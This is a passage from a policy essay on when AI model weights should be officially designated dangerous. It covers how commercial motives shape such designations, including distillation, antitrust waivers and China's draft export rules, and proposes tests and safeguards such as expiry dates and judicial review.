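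Officials may have had their own motives. The administration had been fighting Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and had labeled the company a supply chain risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. But Herrera and Nolan note reports that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. They also describe suspicions that a South Korean company with access to Mythos had ties to China, although the company named in press reports denied it. Any of these could have influenced the decision, and no published account proves which did.

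The June order also differs from the designation this section discusses, because it hurt the owner's business. It shows only that companies with money at stake can start a process that ends in an official finding of danger, and that the finding can rest on evidence no outsider has seen. If an owner wanted its own weights designated, officials would hear even less disagreement, since the best-informed party would support the designation.

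### Distillation, lost profits and antitrust

Leading AI companies already describe distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities that causes them commercial losses, as a security threat. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) referred to the "so-called" distillation attacks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported, and presented distillation as part of a general search for better training data. The three companies now share information to detect distillation attempts that break their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reported that US officials have estimated that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profits.

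A broken contract or a lost sale doesn't endanger anyone's life. The security argument is that Chinese companies release the copied abilities in open-weight models, which lack the original's external safeguards. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group through which the companies share information. He said that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped narrow the lead to 4 to 6 months. If he is right, distillation gives attackers and foreign governments powerful models sooner and leaves defenders less time to prepare.

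But a distilled model may not copy every ability equally well. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Yet Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as top US models in government tests of hacking ability. Fable blocked many hacking requests, so its answers would have been a poor source of that skill. If Kratsios is right, the abilities Moonshot took from Anthropic were probably much more valuable than dangerous.

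The companies also want some protection from antitrust law, which bars competitors from certain agreements, such as a pact to hold back products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow waiver so that rival developers can coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The request is separate from the campaign against distillation, but both would involve rivals cooperating in the name of security. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an exemption to the yearly defense bill.

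Critics think the safety argument hides a commercial motive. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which four members of Congress introduced in July, would cover both kinds of cooperation. In Just Security, advisers to the sponsors argue that the bill's conditions would make abuse highly unlikely. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing listed risks, such as weapons development or theft by China. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing on a delay. The "exclusive purpose" requirement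 is the most important protection here, and possibly the hardest to apply, because a company that loses a great deal of money to distillation always has a commercial reason to fight it as well.

### China's draft export rules

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed licenses for exporting the weights and core technology of its leading models. A spokesperson for the commerce ministry gave safety reasons, including the danger that non-state groups could misuse the technology to attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads the draft as covering a model that meets any one of three conditions:

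- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that include its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure such as overall performance, specialized ability, number of requests, safety or training efficiency.

The Straits Times describes the conditions differently, saying a model would also have to be trained on "important data", meaning data that might endanger national security or public safety if leaked.

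None of the three conditions measures danger directly. On ChinaTalk's reading, a model could need an export license because it is popular, or because it is one of the ten safest in the world. A developer could also avoid the size limit by building a slightly smaller model. No Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by October, but four were above 2 trillion parameters.

ChinaTalk describes the rules on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property. It quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that only strict protection of intellectual property could safeguard China's key technologies and prevent major risks. Someone who holds that view has no reason to treat danger and commercial value as separate concerns.

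Parts of the draft would still make sense as safety rules. Weights that are already public would be exempt, and Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft does not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. A Chinese company could therefore keep its safeguards in place while serving customers abroad. But a rule meant only to protect Chinese companies' sales might look the same, since they could keep selling access to their models while withholding the weights.

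American officials have also treated computing power as a sign of danger. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes a leaked draft of a January 2025 export rule. The draft claimed that experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, those trained with 10^26 operations, would significantly reduce the barriers to activities that threaten national security. The drafters worried, among other things, that these models would help non-experts with weapons of mass destruction. They based a legal threshold on a prediction about models that had yet to appear.

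### Earlier labels that spread

Officials have used nuclear secrecy to protect reputations. In a 1947 memo, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled US nuclear secrets, told staff to withhold documents on radiation experiments with human subjects that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He wanted them classified as secret, although nobody could have used them to build a bomb. A presidential committee described the memo in its 1995 report on the experiments.

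Ordinary overcaution is probably a more common problem. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read shouldn't have been secret. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of all classification was excessive. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, partly because too much secrecy had kept agencies from sharing information.

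Officials' incentives explain much of this. An official rarely gets into trouble for classifying a harmless document but may lose his job for releasing a dangerous one. A commander deciding whether to designate model weights as inherently dangerous would face the same incentives. If he didn't designate them and a thief used them in an attack, he would be publicly blamed. If he designated them unnecessarily, hardly anyone would notice until a guard shot someone to protect the file.

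State laws passed after the Dakota Access Pipeline protests of 2016 and 2017 show how a safety label can come to protect a business project. Oklahoma raised the penalties for trespassing on "critical infrastructure" in 2017, and more than a dozen states passed similar laws. In 2018, Louisiana added pipelines, including those under construction, to its list, making it punishable by up to five years in prison to enter a site without permission. Police soon used the new law to arrest people protesting against the Bayou Bridge Pipeline, though prosecutors later dropped the charges against more than a dozen of them.

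Oil pipelines can be dangerous, and when activists closed valves on pipelines in several states in 2016, the operators called it reckless. But an unfinished pipeline has no oil in it, so someone who walks onto the site can't cause a spill or an explosion. The law gave unfinished pipelines the same protection as working ones, even though at an unfinished site it mainly protected the builder's schedule.

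### Trade-secret law requires no danger

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 protects information that has economic value because it is secret, as long as the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Secret frontier weights should easily qualify, so a thief could be prosecuted even if the company never claimed that its weights were dangerous.

Prosecutors have already used the Economic Espionage Act to protect AI technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. He had copied confidential files about the chips and systems that Google uses to train AI models, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors had to prove that the files were valuable secrets and that Ding meant to benefit someone else, including China's government, but they didn't have to prove that the files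 were dangerous.

Protection under the act can also last after an equally good model becomes free. The company's weights can still be secret and valuable then, because competitors might learn from them how the company trains its models. A thief would still deserve prosecution, but there would be little reason left to treat the weights as a threat to life. A company that mainly wants to protect its investment can rely on trade-secret law, under which a suspect gets a trial.

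### Two tests for a designation

A commercial motive doesn't disprove a danger. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), endorsed international limits on these refrigerant gases. Critics noted that the company was well placed to sell the replacements, but the gases were damaging the ozone layer, and the limits worked. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra can break into a well-secured simulated network regardless of how much money OpenAI makes from it. If officials ignored every warning from an interested party, they would lose the advice of most people who understand the models.

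Examining the designation is more useful than guessing at the motives behind it. The first test is whether the weights would still be designated dangerous if they had no market value. Plutonium passes this test, because Britain still guards all of its civil plutonium, about 140 tonnes, even though it decided in 2025 to put it beyond use instead of making it into fuel. The second test is whether the designation would end once an equally capable model was free to download, since stealing the weights would then add almost no danger.

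| Measure | Would it stand if the model had no market value? | Would it lapse once an equal model was free? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 Commerce order | Probably, if hacking was the real concern | Not automatically, because it applied "until further notice" |
| July 2026 antitrust bill | In theory, since companies must act only against listed risks | It has no such rule for particular models |
| China's draft export rules | Partly, but the condition based on popularity would not | No, although weights that are already public are exempt |

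Officials could sincerely answer yes to the first test and still be wrong, so outsiders should also look at which models they leave out. Suppose a government designates six models, all owned by large companies. If it never tested a cheap biology model from a university, or a hacking tool that earns no money, it probably picked out valuable models first and then asked whether they were dangerous. The companies might still deserve the protection, but the selection would be a reason to check whether they do.

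The second test could give owners another reason to lobby against free models, because an owner would lose its designation when a free model caught up. An owner could also insist that no free model was equal to its own, since no two models are identical. The comparison should therefore cover only the dangerous ability that justified the designation. If a model was designated because it could break into hospital networks, a free model that does this just as well should count as its equal, even if it is worse at other tasks.

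### Which safeguards would help

**An outside decision-maker** is the most obvious safeguard. Neither the owner nor a competitor should decide whether weights are dangerous, but both should be free to submit evidence. Officials should record who contacts them and any financial interest that person has. In June, such a record would have disclosed Amazon's investment and the names of the other callers from the start. Taking the decision away from companies isn't enough, because a government can also have an interest or a grudge. The testers should work separately from officials who are in a dispute with the developer or negotiating a contract with it.

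Published criteria would let outsiders check whether officials treat similar models alike. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Since the June order, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to rate methods of getting around safeguards. They would score each method on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion would have shown that Amazon's example was weak. The companies shouldn't make the final decision on a standard that will apply to their own products, but a government could adopt the useful parts.

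Officials would have to keep some details secret, because attackers could learn what to try from a full list of test questions, and developers could use it to prepare a model for the test. Officials could still publish the abilities they test, the passing scores and the free model they used for comparison.

An expiry date of about three months, to match the open-weight lag, keeps a designation from continuing because officials forgot to review it. Lutnick's June letter had no end date, so the restriction lasted until he was satisfied. Export law has a better model in its holding category for newly controlled technology, where controls normally lapse after a year unless the government extends them. Mayer Brown suggested in the Mondaq analysis that Commerce could publish its technical limits through this category. A year is too long for AI, but controls should lapse by default.

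Judicial review works best when the people a decision harms can afford a lawyer. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the June order because its employees in Canada had lost access to Fable. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, sooner than most courts would decide such a case. The 2018 export law also excludes most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency's decision in court, though a judge can still consider whether the agency had the power to act.

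A designation that helps the owner may never be challenged in court. The company is getting free protection, its competitors can't see the evidence, and the person most likely to be hurt is a future thief who doesn't know about the designation. A judge should therefore review every designation that would allow deadly force, without waiting for a complaint. An independent lawyer with access to the secret evidence could argue against the designation. Some American courts already appoint such lawyers in surveillance cases, where the target usually doesn't know about the hearing.

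Finally, the law should forbid officials from using computing power, parameter count, training cost or revenue as proof of danger. They can use these numbers to choose which models to test first, but a higher training cost mainly means that the owner has a larger investment to protect.
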